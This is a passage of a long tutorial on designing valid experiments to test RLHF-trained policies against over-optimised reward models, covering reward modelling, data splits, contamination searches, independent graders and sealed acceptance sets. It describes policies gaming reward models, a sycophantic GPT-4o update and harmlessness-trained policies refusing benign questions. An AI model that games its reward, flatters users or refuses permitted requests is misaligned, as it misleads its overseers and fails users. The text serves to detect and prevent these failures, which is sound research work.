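# Designing a valid post-optimisation experiment: frozen rewards, registered checkpoints and separate acceptance data

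## Why a reward model has to be tested after optimisation

Developers rarely release a language model straight after its initial training on text. They first adjust it, in a stage called post-training, so that its answers suit the people who will use it. For much of this work they rely on a reward model, a second model that scores responses, because human graders could not keep pace. They then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. A post-optimisation experiment tests whether this training improved the language model, using a measure that was not used in training. A higher reward score cannot show this, because training will usually raise the score whether or not the answers improve.

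### From preference labels to a trained policy

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and the same model before optimisation the base policy. Suppose a team wants to post-train an assistant and has 10,000 prompts like those its users send. The base policy writes two responses to a prompt, and a grader picks the better one using a written rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The rubric might give half the weight to accuracy and the rest to completeness and tone. Each choice is a preference label, with one chosen and one rejected response.

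The team then fits a reward model to the labels. The usual formula, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also use, is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the score. If the first response scores one point higher than the second, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a grader prefers it. If it scores two points higher, the chance is 88 per cent. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the graders' labels as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself, and the labels don't show whether either response in a pair was good.

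Some teams skip the fitting and have a judge, either a model or a person, apply the rubric to each response and add up the weighted criteria. Both methods produce a proxy reward, the score that training is meant to raise.

There are two common ways to optimise against the proxy reward. The first is reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, and PPO updates the policy under an objective that limits the size of each step. The team saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The second is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the team keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

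Both forms move the outputs away from those of the base policy, and KL divergence measures how far. For a trained policy π and a base policy π₀ it is the average, over responses y that π writes, of

ln π(y | x) − ln π₀(y | x)

in units called nats. At 1 nat, a typical response from the trained policy is about 2.7 times as likely under that policy as under the base policy. Best-of-n has a simple formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, use to place their experiments on this scale. It gives 1.8 nats for the best of 16 responses and 5.9 for the best of 1,024.

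The team compares the proxy reward with a gold reference, a more trusted measure of quality kept out of training. Human judgement is the obvious choice, but it is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large fixed reward model, which produced the preference labels for smaller proxy models and then scored the policies trained with those proxies. This makes thousands of measurements affordable, but it assumes that the gap between a large model and a small one resembles the gap between people and a model. Nobody can check that assumption inside the simulation.

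### Over-optimisation is not overfitting

Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward still rises while the gold reference falls. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) write in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that optimising against a fixed reward model almost always improves the score from that model, but that performance by human standards improves only at first and then often declines.

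Over-optimisation is easily confused with overfitting, and the difference determines what a test must contain. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes the two by whether the measure has changed. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, by the same measure. An over-optimised policy earns more proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but that reward never quite matched what people wanted.

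The illustrative team's policy has overfitted if its scores from a single reward model average 5.0 on its training prompts and 3.5 on fresh prompts of the same difficulty. If the scores average 5.0 on both sets but graders prefer the base policy's answers, the problem is over-optimisation. Testing on more fresh prompts would not reveal this problem as long as the same reward model scored the answers.

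A second reward model helps a little in detecting over-optimisation. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against the first model and tracked its score on the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. A split like this catches the quirks of one fitted model, but not a preference present in both halves of the labels, such as graders' fondness for long or flattering answers, because both models will learn it. Lambert's example of flattery is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chat models, after which the model congratulated a user who reported feeling like a god and a prophet. He adds that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive.

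### Why accuracy on held-out pairs does not settle the matter

A quick way to test a reward model is to measure its accuracy on held-out preference pairs, which is how often it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. The test is sound for what it measures, but the pairs come from before optimisation, and optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that the pairs hardly contain.

Suppose the team's reward model gives its highest scores to a worthless kind of response that the base policy writes once in a thousand attempts. About 0.2 per cent of held-out pairs will contain such a response, so even if the reward model gets every one of those pairs wrong, its accuracy drops by only 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice. Best-of-16 sampling will produce the worthless response on 1.6 per cent of prompts and pick it each time. Best-of-1,024 will pick it on 64 per cent.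 Reinforcement learning can make the response even more frequent, since every reward makes it more likely to come up again.

Real flaws of this type can be mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned during training to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Held-out pairs would reveal this flaw only if enough of them compared an apologetic response with a better one.

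*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent benefit from testing a reward model on responses from the policy to be trained, rather than on responses from many models. The researchers made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in one training set. Each model served in turn as the gold reference, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the gain available from optimising against the gold model a policy kept when it was optimised against the proxy instead. The proxy's accuracy on responses from many models predicted that share with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. When the test responses came only from the model to be optimised, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.65. One likely reason is that those responses came from the policy before training, while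 the test needs responses from the trained policy, which do not exist until training has run.

Wen and colleagues also found that reward models of nearly equal accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. If anything, their set-up probably overstates how well accuracy predicts policy quality. Random label flips make a reward model noisy, but policies tend to exploit systematic flaws, and a systematic bias in the shared training data would affect both the gold model and the proxy.

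### How well benchmarks have predicted trained policies

A stricter check is to train policies against real reward models and have people judge the results. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using nine popular reward models that scored high on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark of chosen and rejected responses. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and had each reward model pick out preferred and rejected responses. They then trained one policy per reward model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from such pairs without sampling new responses during training. They put the nine policies and three unmodified models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers. The site collected 12,190 votes over six days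 in September 2024.

The base policy scored 1178 on the Arena's scale. The best of the nine trained policies reached 1216, and four had confidence intervals wholly above the base's. Another four scored slightly below the base, between 1172 and 1176, but their intervals overlapped its interval, so the votes do not show that training either helped or hurt them. The policy trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' Arena scores.

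Frick and colleagues built their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, whose scores reached a correlation of 0.77 with the human results. They searched 12 metrics in 12 domains for good predictors and measured the correlation on the same nine policies, so some of the fit is luck. For nearly every metric, a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the trained policy's performance better than its average score did, which may be a more useful finding than the correlation. One would expect this if training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model gets wrong. The experiment covers only one base model and one training method, DPO, which Frick and colleagues think is less prone to over-optimisation than PPO.

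Malik and colleagues compared best-of-16 sampling with PPO. Their benchmark uses mostly unpublished human prompts and tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. For best-of-16 sampling from a single small model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, the benchmark scores of 113 reward models correlated strongly (0.87) with average performance on seven downstream tests. They then ran PPO from the same model with 17 of the reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting policy's average on those tests was 54.1.

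| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy and matching prompts (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but poor on the benchmark (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different family, or different training prompts (5) | 65.6–72.9 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different tests, so scores can only be compared within a column. The first two rows hold what Malik and colleagues call on-policy reward models, and the last row holds the off-policy ones. Three of the off-policy models were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is related to the Tulu policy but had different post-training. These three ranked highest of all seventeen reward models under best-of-16 but near the bottom after PPO. Training with the one that had the highest benchmark score left the policy at 54.5,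 almost exactly where it began and about the same as training with a reward model that scored 21.9 on the benchmark, which is worse than guessing. The nine models in the top row spanned 19 points on the benchmark, but their results after PPO spanned only 1.2.

For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the PPO result from the best intermediate checkpoint across several training configurations, chosen using the same tests they report. The best of several noisy scores overstates the winner's quality (selection bias, or the winner's curse), so the order within the top row is weak evidence. The gap between families is harder to dismiss because it reappeared when they reran the mismatched reward models with a weaker KL penalty.

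Could a better set of pairs close the distance? Kim and colleagues come nearest to showing that it could, in mathematics, where a correct answer can serve as the gold reference. They took 14 public reward models, drew 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems, and traced how the proxy score and the gold score moved as n grew. Their degree of over-optimisation, γ, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve:

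γ = ∫ |gold − proxy| / ∫ gold

A γ of zero means that the curves coincide. Measuring γ for one reward model takes more than 500,000 generated responses, so Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs for a smaller test, based on pairs of responses, to see which would predict it. The RewardBench design for mathematics, which pairs a human solution with an answer from an unaligned GPT-4, predicted almost none of the variation in γ, with an r² between 0.01 and 0.03. A design that compared three correct responses with three incorrect ones from varied models, and gave credit only if every correct response outscored every incorrect one, reached 0.84 to 0.94. Length partly explains why the RewardBench design failed. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could sort many pairs by length alone.

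One benchmark design had an r² close to 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with results after PPO, while other designs exceeded 0.83 with those results. Kim and colleagues conclude that γ should be used to check benchmarks, not as a target for designing them. Each figure is based on 14 reward models, so the exact ranking of the 16 designs is also uncertain.

Benchmarks of pairs are thus good at weeding out very poor reward models. The worst one in Malik and colleagues' trial scored 6.1 on the benchmark, and its policy fell from 54.1 to 38.0. The benchmarks are much less good at separating the candidates a serious team would consider, especially when the team trains with reinforcement learning. Every correlation in these studies also compares reward models with one another. The illustrative team has one reward model and wants to know whether one policy improved, and a correlation of 0.87 across 113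 other reward models is little evidence of that.

A team that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs still has to test for over-optimisation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this kind of retraining with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and it never disappeared. The team also has to test its own policy after its own training, because it can't look up a safe amount of optimisation in other people's results. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of reward exploitation in weight training, best-of-n selection and prompt optimisation, finds the failure in all three but does not fit a single law to them, because the studies differ in their tasks, evaluators and measures.

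### The four stages of the experiment

A valid experiment has four stages, and their order matters because each stage fixes something the next relies on. In reward modelling, the team trains a reward model on labels, checks it on held-out pairs and then freezes everything that can affect its scores. In policy optimisation, the team trains the policy against that frozen reward, saves checkpoints at preset amounts of optimisation and chooses one using prompts reserved for that purpose. In diagnostic comparison, it compares the proxy reward with the gold reference to find out what the optimisation did. In final acceptance, it opens a sealed set of prompts once and uses the gold reference to decide whether the chosen checkpoint replaces the base policy.

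| Stage | What it delivers | What can invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | A frozen reward model with a known accuracy on held-out pairs | Prompts that reappear in later stages; graders who favour length or flattery; treating accuracy as proof that the reward suits this policy |
| Policy optimisation | Checkpoints at planned amounts of optimisation, and a choice among them | A reward model or judge that changes during the run; extra runs or checkpoints after a look at the scores |
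| Diagnostic comparison | An account of where proxy and gold agree and part | A gold judge with the same biases as the reward model; averages that hide one class of failure; a change in the mix of failures |
| Final acceptance | One decision to accept or reject | Earlier use of the sealed prompts, which wears a test suite out; several candidates tried in turn; a pass mark set after the result |

The hazards of diagnosis are the least obvious. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot policies, found a reward model that was good overall at telling success from failure but poor at detecting one class of error, picking up the wrong object. Optimising against that reward could raise both task success and wrong-object failures, so a team that tracked only the success rate would have seen progress and missed the added failures.

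A change in the mix of failures can also make a sound reward look broken. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studied tasks in which success has two requirements. In its mathematics example, the answer must be correct and in the right format, and a small checker scores the format. The paper audited the checker by its AUC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, for which 0.5 is chance. Before training, 42 per cent of responses had the right format, most failures were in the wrong format, and the checker's AUC was 0.92. After training, 98 per cent had the right format. Nearly all the remaining failures were wrong answers in the right format, which a format checker cannot detect, and its AUC fell to 0.51. A feasibility checker in a second domain fell from 0.80 to 0.51 in the same way.

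The format checker had not got worse, since its AUC against responses that broke the format was still 0.995. If q is the share of failures that already satisfy the checker's condition, a perfect checker has an AUC of 1 − q/2 against all failures. As the policy improved, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96, which lowered a perfect checker's AUC from 0.92 to 0.52. A team that mistook this fall for decay and retrained the checker on fresh outputs could damage it. In an experiment on electrocardiogram data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that such retraining made a component checker worse on responses from outside the current policy. The remedy is to test each component on its own kind of failure, and to keep examples of that failure in the test set after the policy has stopped producing them.

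Faults in some of the four stages do more harm than faults in others. If the illustrative team's reward model scores apologies too highly, the policy will learn to apologise, graders will dislike it at the final stage, and the team will have wasted a training run. But if somebody has already used the sealed prompts to choose between checkpoints, the same policy may pass, and there is no later stage where the team could detect the problem.

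## Splitting the data so that no stage sees another's

The illustrative team divides its 10,000 prompts into six sets before it trains anything. Each set is used for one purpose, and each prompt stays in its set for the whole experiment.

| Split | Prompts | Its job | What leaks if the team merges it with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training | 5,000 | Supply the labelled pairs that the reward model learns from | With policy optimisation: the policy trains on prompts whose labels the reward model has partly memorised, so the proxy reward looks more reliable than it is |
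| Reward-model validation | 500 | Measure accuracy on held-out pairs | With reward-model training: the accuracy figure counts memorised pairs |
| Policy optimisation | 2,500 | Supply the prompts that the policy answers during training | With selection: the checkpoint that has memorised most looks best |
| Selection | 500 | Choose among the registered checkpoints | With acceptance: the winner's lucky score becomes the final result |
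| Diagnostic | 500 | Explain what optimisation did | With acceptance: people read the failures, fix them, and then pass a test made of the same prompts |
| Acceptance | 1,000 | Accept or reject the chosen checkpoint, once | With any other set: no untouched evidence remains |

The sizes are invented, and the right number of acceptance prompts depends on how small an improvement the team needs to detect.

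Some of these mergers do far more harm than others. A team short of prompts could defend reusing the reward model's training prompts for policy optimisation. The policy writes fresh responses to those prompts, so no memorised label fits them exactly, and later stages can still detect inflated scores. Bai and colleagues (2022) reused prompts this way in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, taking 137,000 from the training pairs without their responses and adding 369,000 written by a language model.

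Training a model on the acceptance set can inflate its score there. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately fine-tuned tiny models on the public test sets of HELM-lite, a suite of ten benchmarks. One model with about 69 million parameters scored 89.7 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions, after training on those questions. The best model on the public leaderboard in May 2025 scored 80.9 per cent. The tiny model scored below 3 per cent on each of the other nine benchmarks, which made the cheating obvious, but only because the model could do nothing else. A capable assistant that had seen a tenth of its acceptance set would gain a few points there and behave normally everywhere else.

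### Why shuffling the rows is not enough

Shuffling the list of prompts and cutting it into six sets works only if the prompts are unrelated, and real prompts seldom are. Suppose the team's 10,000 prompts come from 2,500 conversations of four prompts each. After a shuffle, about 98 per cent of the acceptance prompts will share a conversation with at least one of the 7,500 prompts used to train the reward model or the policy. Even with only two prompts per conversation, 75 per cent will.

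The team should therefore split the data by group rather than by row. It links two prompts if they share a conversation, a source document or an author, groups all prompts connected directly or indirectly, and puts each group into a single set. Groups can be very large, since one busy user who pasted in passages from many documents might connect a thousand prompts. The simplest solution is to put the very large groups into reward-model training, but the acceptance set then underrepresents heavy users, and the team should report by how much.

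If the data is split by date and the newest prompts are kept for acceptance, earlier training data can't contain them. The test also resembles deployment, where the assistant meets prompts written after its training. *SGAnalog* (2026), a benchmark of circuit designs from public code repositories, records a date for each circuit so that users can compare it with a model's training cutoff. It describes weaknesses in this method that also apply to chat prompts. Old and new items may differ in difficulty, matching designs can appear on both sides of the boundary, and an earlier version of a design may have been public before the recorded date. The protection also ends when models are trained on more recent data. No circuit in the benchmark's fixed set is dated after the reported cutoff of Claude Opus 5, which was released in July 2026.

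### Near-duplicates, and what the searches miss

Two strangers can send almost the same prompt, so after grouping the team still has to look for near-copies across the sets. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a language model, describes a common method. It turns each text into the set of all its seven-character sequences, or 7-grams, and compares two such sets A and B by their Jaccard similarity:

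J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no elements in common. The Beam developers used a threshold of 0.95 when comparing training samples with each other.

Comparing every pair of texts in a large corpus would take too long, but MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing make the search feasible. MinHash uses a hash function to turn each n-gram in a text into a number, and keeps the smallest. The probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. A hundred hash functions therefore give each text a signature of a hundred numbers, and the fraction that match between two signatures estimates the texts' similarity. Locality-sensitive hashing then divides the signatures into bands and compares two texts only if all the numbers in at least one band match. With 20 bands of five numbers, it retrieves more than 99.9 per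 cent of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and fewer than 5 per cent of pairs with a similarity of 0.3.

The method can miss a question copied into a much longer document, as the Beam report acknowledges. A question of 100 characters contains 94 7-grams. If someone pastes it into a document of 5,000 characters, the Jaccard similarity is only about 0.02. The share of the question's text that appears in the corpus is a better measure for this case. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for very large text collections, cuts each test item into 50-character strings and counts how many occur anywhere in the corpus. It classes an item as clean if fewer than 20 per cent do and as dirty if at least 80 per cent do.

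Neither measure detects paraphrases. *INFUSER* (2026), a study of self-training for reasoning, searched 2.15 million training samples for near-copies of its development set, using 13-word sequences and a threshold of 0.8, and found none. The study acknowledges that this search is deliberately insensitive to paraphrases, summaries and reformulated facts, so the result rules out little beyond copying.

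In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data, for what they call semantic duplicates. These are training items from which a model could learn to solve a test item although the wording differs. They compared embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found duplicates for 76 per cent of the problems in one programming benchmark, CodeForces, and for every problem in another, MBPP. When they ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs, no single method removed more than 6.5 per cent of them.

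Those numbers should be interpreted with care. The Olmo team had already filtered the data, so the remaining duplicates were the kind that such filters miss. The definition of a duplicate is also broad. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will have several such functions.

The fine-tuning experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues are harder to discount. They split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both. On MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on the held-out half still rose by 10 to 11 points. There was no gain on a related benchmark, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance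 on it.

Deleting duplicated items from a test therefore may not remove the benefit of having trained on them. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of public brain-scan datasets, makes a related point about a popular check in which researchers score a model on the official test set, remove every image that also occurs in the training data, and score it again. If the score doesn't fall, they conclude that the benchmark was sound. The audit calls an unchanged score the dangerous outcome because people routinely misread it, and adds a third score on images from an outside source. The MuSR result suggests one way the second score could mislead. The leak had raised scores on both halves equally, so removing the seen half would not have changed the overall score.

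Whether the illustrative team can count such a gain as real depends on what it claims. If the team claims only that the assistant is better on prompts like its users', learning the style of those prompts is a legitimate improvement. If it claims that the assistant has become better at reasoning, it needs acceptance prompts from a source that supplied none of the training prompts.

The best practical way to search for contamination at present is to run a filter that takes little compute and have a language model judge the pairs it flags. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's developers compared every post-training sample with every question in 30 benchmarks on two similarity measures, one of them n-gram overlap. A language model then decided whether each suspect pair was a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer, a leaked method or a harmless resemblance. The developers removed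 20,671 samples, which made up 0.09 per cent of the data but matched 6 per cent of the benchmark questions. They say they did this both to keep their scores honest and because they use the same benchmarks to choose checkpoints, so contamination can leave them with a worse model.

Judges of this kind make mistakes too. Spiesberger and colleagues used one that missed 30 per cent of the CodeForces pairs that people considered partial matches and flagged up to 5.5 per cent of the pairs that people considered unrelated. The illustrative team has only 1,000 acceptance prompts, so it can have a person read the closest few matches for each. When it finds a duplicate, it should delete the training copy, because deleting the acceptance prompt would gradually remove common questions from the test.

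### Leaks that pass through another model

A team can keep all six lists disjoint and still leak, because other models and datasets enter the experiment with histories of their own.

Suppose the team downloads a public reward model whose training pairs included 300 of the acceptance prompts. The policy never trains on those prompts, but the reward model is unusually accurate on them. If the finished product uses best-of-n sampling, the reward model will also pick the answers in the acceptance test, and it will pick better there than it would on new prompts. With reinforcement learning, the effect is indirect, passing through the policy's weights, and is probably smaller. In either case, the team has to check the acceptance set for overlap with the reward model's training data and with any supervised fine-tuning data used for the base policy. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General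 Reward Models* (2025) used 1.25 million reinforcement-learning prompts, none of which overlapped with the prompts used for supervised fine-tuning.

Synthetic data leaks more easily. Bai and colleagues produced their 369,000 extra prompts by showing a language model about ten human-written ones at a time and asking for more. If the illustrative team did this with examples drawn at random from all 10,000 prompts, 65 per cent of the batches would include at least one acceptance prompt, and the output would contain variations on it that no n-gram search could find. The team therefore has to split the prompts before generating new ones, and use only the training sets as examples.

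Well-run projects also copy test data into training data by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the data for Olmo's reinforcement learning contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team reported results on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error.

The hardest leak to repair occurs when the base policy's pretraining text contained the test suite. The team can't retrain the base policy, and often can't see what it was trained on. The experiment compares two versions of the same model, so the effect of their shared exposure partly cancels. Spiesberger and colleagues rely on this when they experiment with Qwen models, whose training data is secret. But if the base policy has already memorised the answers to a fifth of the prompts, it can't improve on those, and a true gain of 5 points on the rest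 shows up as 4 overall. Optimisation might also make the policy more likely to recite memorised answers, which would exaggerate the gain. The only good protection is to use prompts that the team has collected privately and recently. An assistant with a search tool can also look up public answers during the test, so *SGAnalog* ran its baseline tests without tools.

### Separate graders and separate judges

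The graders need splitting as well as the prompts. If the graders who labelled the training pairs also judge the acceptance responses, their biases will affect both the training and the test. For example, if they are too fond of long answers, the reward model will learn this from their labels, the policy will write longer answers to earn more reward, and the same graders will approve. The team should divide its graders before labelling begins, so that no one who labelled a training pair takes part in the acceptance test.

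The same rule applies to models that act as judges. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write questions about implied meaning, discard the half it was least confident in, and judge its own answers during training. The judge agreed with people on 80 of 100 examples. A test on held-out questions from the same process would largely have measured the model's agreement with itself, so the paper used four outside benchmarks, three with fixed answers and one scored by GPT-4.1. On the three with fixed answers, both sizes of the main model gained about 5.5 percentage points on average.

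An acceptance judge that differs from the training judge but uses the same rubric is only partly independent. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies against one judge and evaluated them with a panel of three others from different model families. In some cases, the training judge had given credit that the panel refused. But when the rubric left out an important kind of failure, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the base model. Some of the acceptance graders should therefore compare answers without seeing the rubric.

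### Two reward models from one dataset

In their split-half experiment, Bai and colleagues trained policies against reward models from one half of the preference data and checked them with reward models from the other half. This costs far less than having people grade a whole training run. The reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one version, every policy trained against the largest reward model, and in the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Each version produced seven policies, and each policy was scored by the seven reward models from the other half. To make the scores comparable, they subtracted each reward model's average score on several thousand held-out samples.

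The outside score eventually fell behind in every case, though larger reward models proved more robust.

A little algebra shows what the gap measures. Let q be the true quality of a response, b a bias that both reward models share, and e₁ and e₂ the errors peculiar to each:

r₁ = q + b + e₁  and  r₂ = q + b + e₂

Training against r₁ pushes up all three of its parts. The second reward model's score rises with q and b, but there is no reason to expect it to rise with e₁. Suppose the training score goes up by 3 points, one from each part. The outside score then goes up by 2, while the answers improve by only 1. Comparing the two scores reveals the first model's private error but none of the error the two models share.

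In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, b could be large because both reward models had the same architecture and pretraining, and their labels came from the same pool of workers under the same instructions. The researchers say the experiments are not conclusive, because the two models may share the same failures. They also capped responses at 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, so a preference for longer responses had little chance to appear.

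Their own data had exactly this kind of bias. When collecting labels on harmful requests, they had workers pick the more harmful of two responses, so the reward models learned what to avoid but very little about how to answer a sensitive question well. Many early policies told users to seek therapy at the slightest sign of displeasure. Splitting the data at random would leave the same gap in both halves.

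*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trained policies on HH-RLHF, the dataset that Anthropic released from this work, and then rescored them with reward models that had played no part in the training. Policies that put most weight on harmlessness refused to list the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model rewarded these refusals, while the outside model penalised them. The two did not conflict on a second dataset, whose prompts really were harmful, because refusing was the right answer. An independent scorer can reveal a bias only on prompts where the bias leads to a bad response, so the diagnostic and acceptance sets need plenty of harmless questions that sound risky.

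*Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each response with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It partially defends imperfect scorers by arguing that a fixed bias in either judge moves that judge's whole curve up or down, and therefore can't create or hide a growing gap between the two curves. This is true of a fixed bias, but a shared bias towards long answers isn't fixed, because it adds more to both scores as the answers get longer.

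The split-half check is still worthwhile for the illustrative team, which would train two reward models on 2,500 prompts each, optimise against one and use the other for early warning. Training on half the labels weakens the reward model. A formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data implies a loss of about one percentage point of accuracy at most, although they had far more labels than this team. A warning from the second model is good evidence of over-optimisation, but the absence of a warning does little to rule it out.

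### Who holds the acceptance set

An acceptance set stays sealed only if the people training the policy can't open it, so someone outside the training team has to hold it. The team should give this custodian the checkpoint. The custodian then runs it on the prompts, passes the responses to graders in random order without saying which policy wrote them, and reports the result. If the policy or a judge runs on another company's servers, that company receives the prompts, so the custodian needs an agreement that the company will neither keep them nor train on them.

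The custodian also has to limit how much detail the team receives about the results. An accept or reject decision gives the team at most one bit of information about the set. An exact count of wins over 1,000 prompts gives up to 10 bits, and a list of which prompts were won and lost gives up to 1,000. With that list, the team could target the failures in its next training run. Even a properly disjoint set stops being an independent test if a team queries it often enough.

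In July 2026 the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) launched a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which it acts as a neutral third party and tests models on unreleased data. Data providers submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs in a closed environment. NIST then publishes each model's name, scores and margins of uncertainty. The *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all with images: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, 10,000 on checking genetic variants and 3,000 on recognising public-safety events.

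A custodian can disclose details of a test without spoiling it. For the genetics test, NIST (2026) has published the task, the prompt format, the origin of the correct answers and the scoring formula, which averages the rates of missed errors and false alarms. Only the images and their answers stay secret. NIST made the images in April 2026, but they may depict older sequencing data, so keeping them secret now doesn't prove that the underlying data was previously unseen. Data providers also keep their own copies, so secrecy wouldn't protect the test from a company that supplied both a dataset and a model, unless NIST barred companies from doing both.

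AITE is at an early stage. It began with results from a single model, and NIST cautions in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Other custodians give more feedback. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* asks entrants for code that predicts whether an AI system answered a question correctly. It runs the code on records it has never released and returns a score for every submission from September to November 2026. That much feedback suits a contest, where entrants are supposed to improve as they go, but would be wrong for an acceptance test.

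The illustrative team can't use AITE, because none of the initial tasks involves open-ended answers to users. Instead, it can give its 1,000 acceptance prompts to a colleague outside the project before training starts, delete its own copies, and agree that the colleague will send back one decision. The colleague should hold back the detailed results until the team has retired the set.

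## Freezing the reward model, the rubric and the judge

Before policy optimisation starts, the team freezes everything that can alter a score, because a scorer that changes halfway through could undermine the experiment even if the prompts are sealed. The team saves each file and records its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character gives a different hash, so anyone can check later that the team used the version it saved.

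| Part | What to fix | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Weights | Further training, or a switch to lower numerical precision, moves the scores |
| | Tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads | A new version splits the same response differently |
| | Input template, including the length limit | A shorter limit leaves the ends of long responses ungraded |
| | Score normalisation | Subtracting each batch's own average keeps the average at zero, which hides any trend |
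| | Ensemble rule, if the team combines several reward models | Scores of 4, 4 and 1 beat three scores of 2.5 on the mean but lose on the minimum |
| Rubric | Text of the criteria | "Is accurate" and "makes no false statement" can lead to different verdicts |
| | Weights and aggregation formula | Two responses can swap places |
| Judge | Exact model version | A new version can be harsher, more lenient or unable to tell responses apart |
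| | Prompt and sampling settings | A reworded prompt or a higher temperature (more randomness) changes the verdicts |
| | Parser, which extracts the score from the judge's text | A parser that takes the first number reads "2 errors, score 8" as 2 |
| | Treatment of refusals | Scoring a refusal as zero steers the policy away from topics the judge won't grade |
| | Treatment of ties | With 300 wins, 200 losses and 500 ties, the win rate is 60 per cent without the ties and 55 per cent if each counts as half a win |

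Small changes in a rubric's wording can change which judges grade most harshly. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had language models grade student essays before and after rewording the rubric. The order of the judges from harshest to most lenient hardly changed in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed more in English (0.56).

The parser also needs rules for odd cases, such as scores the rubric doesn't allow. The Portuguese rubric allowed only multiples of 40, but a judge might return 100. Sunkavalli had decided beforehand to move such scores to the nearest permitted value, or to the lower one if two were equally near. A score of 100 therefore became 80, and the original score remained in the records.

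### The rubric as a formula

A rubric becomes a reward only when a formula combines its criteria. *Rubric Dropout* uses a common one:

R(x, y) = Σ wₖ sₖ(x, y) / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge marks response y to prompt x as meeting the criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose the illustrative team's rubric has four criteria, and the judge grades two responses.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
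|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no factual error | 5 | 1 | 0 |
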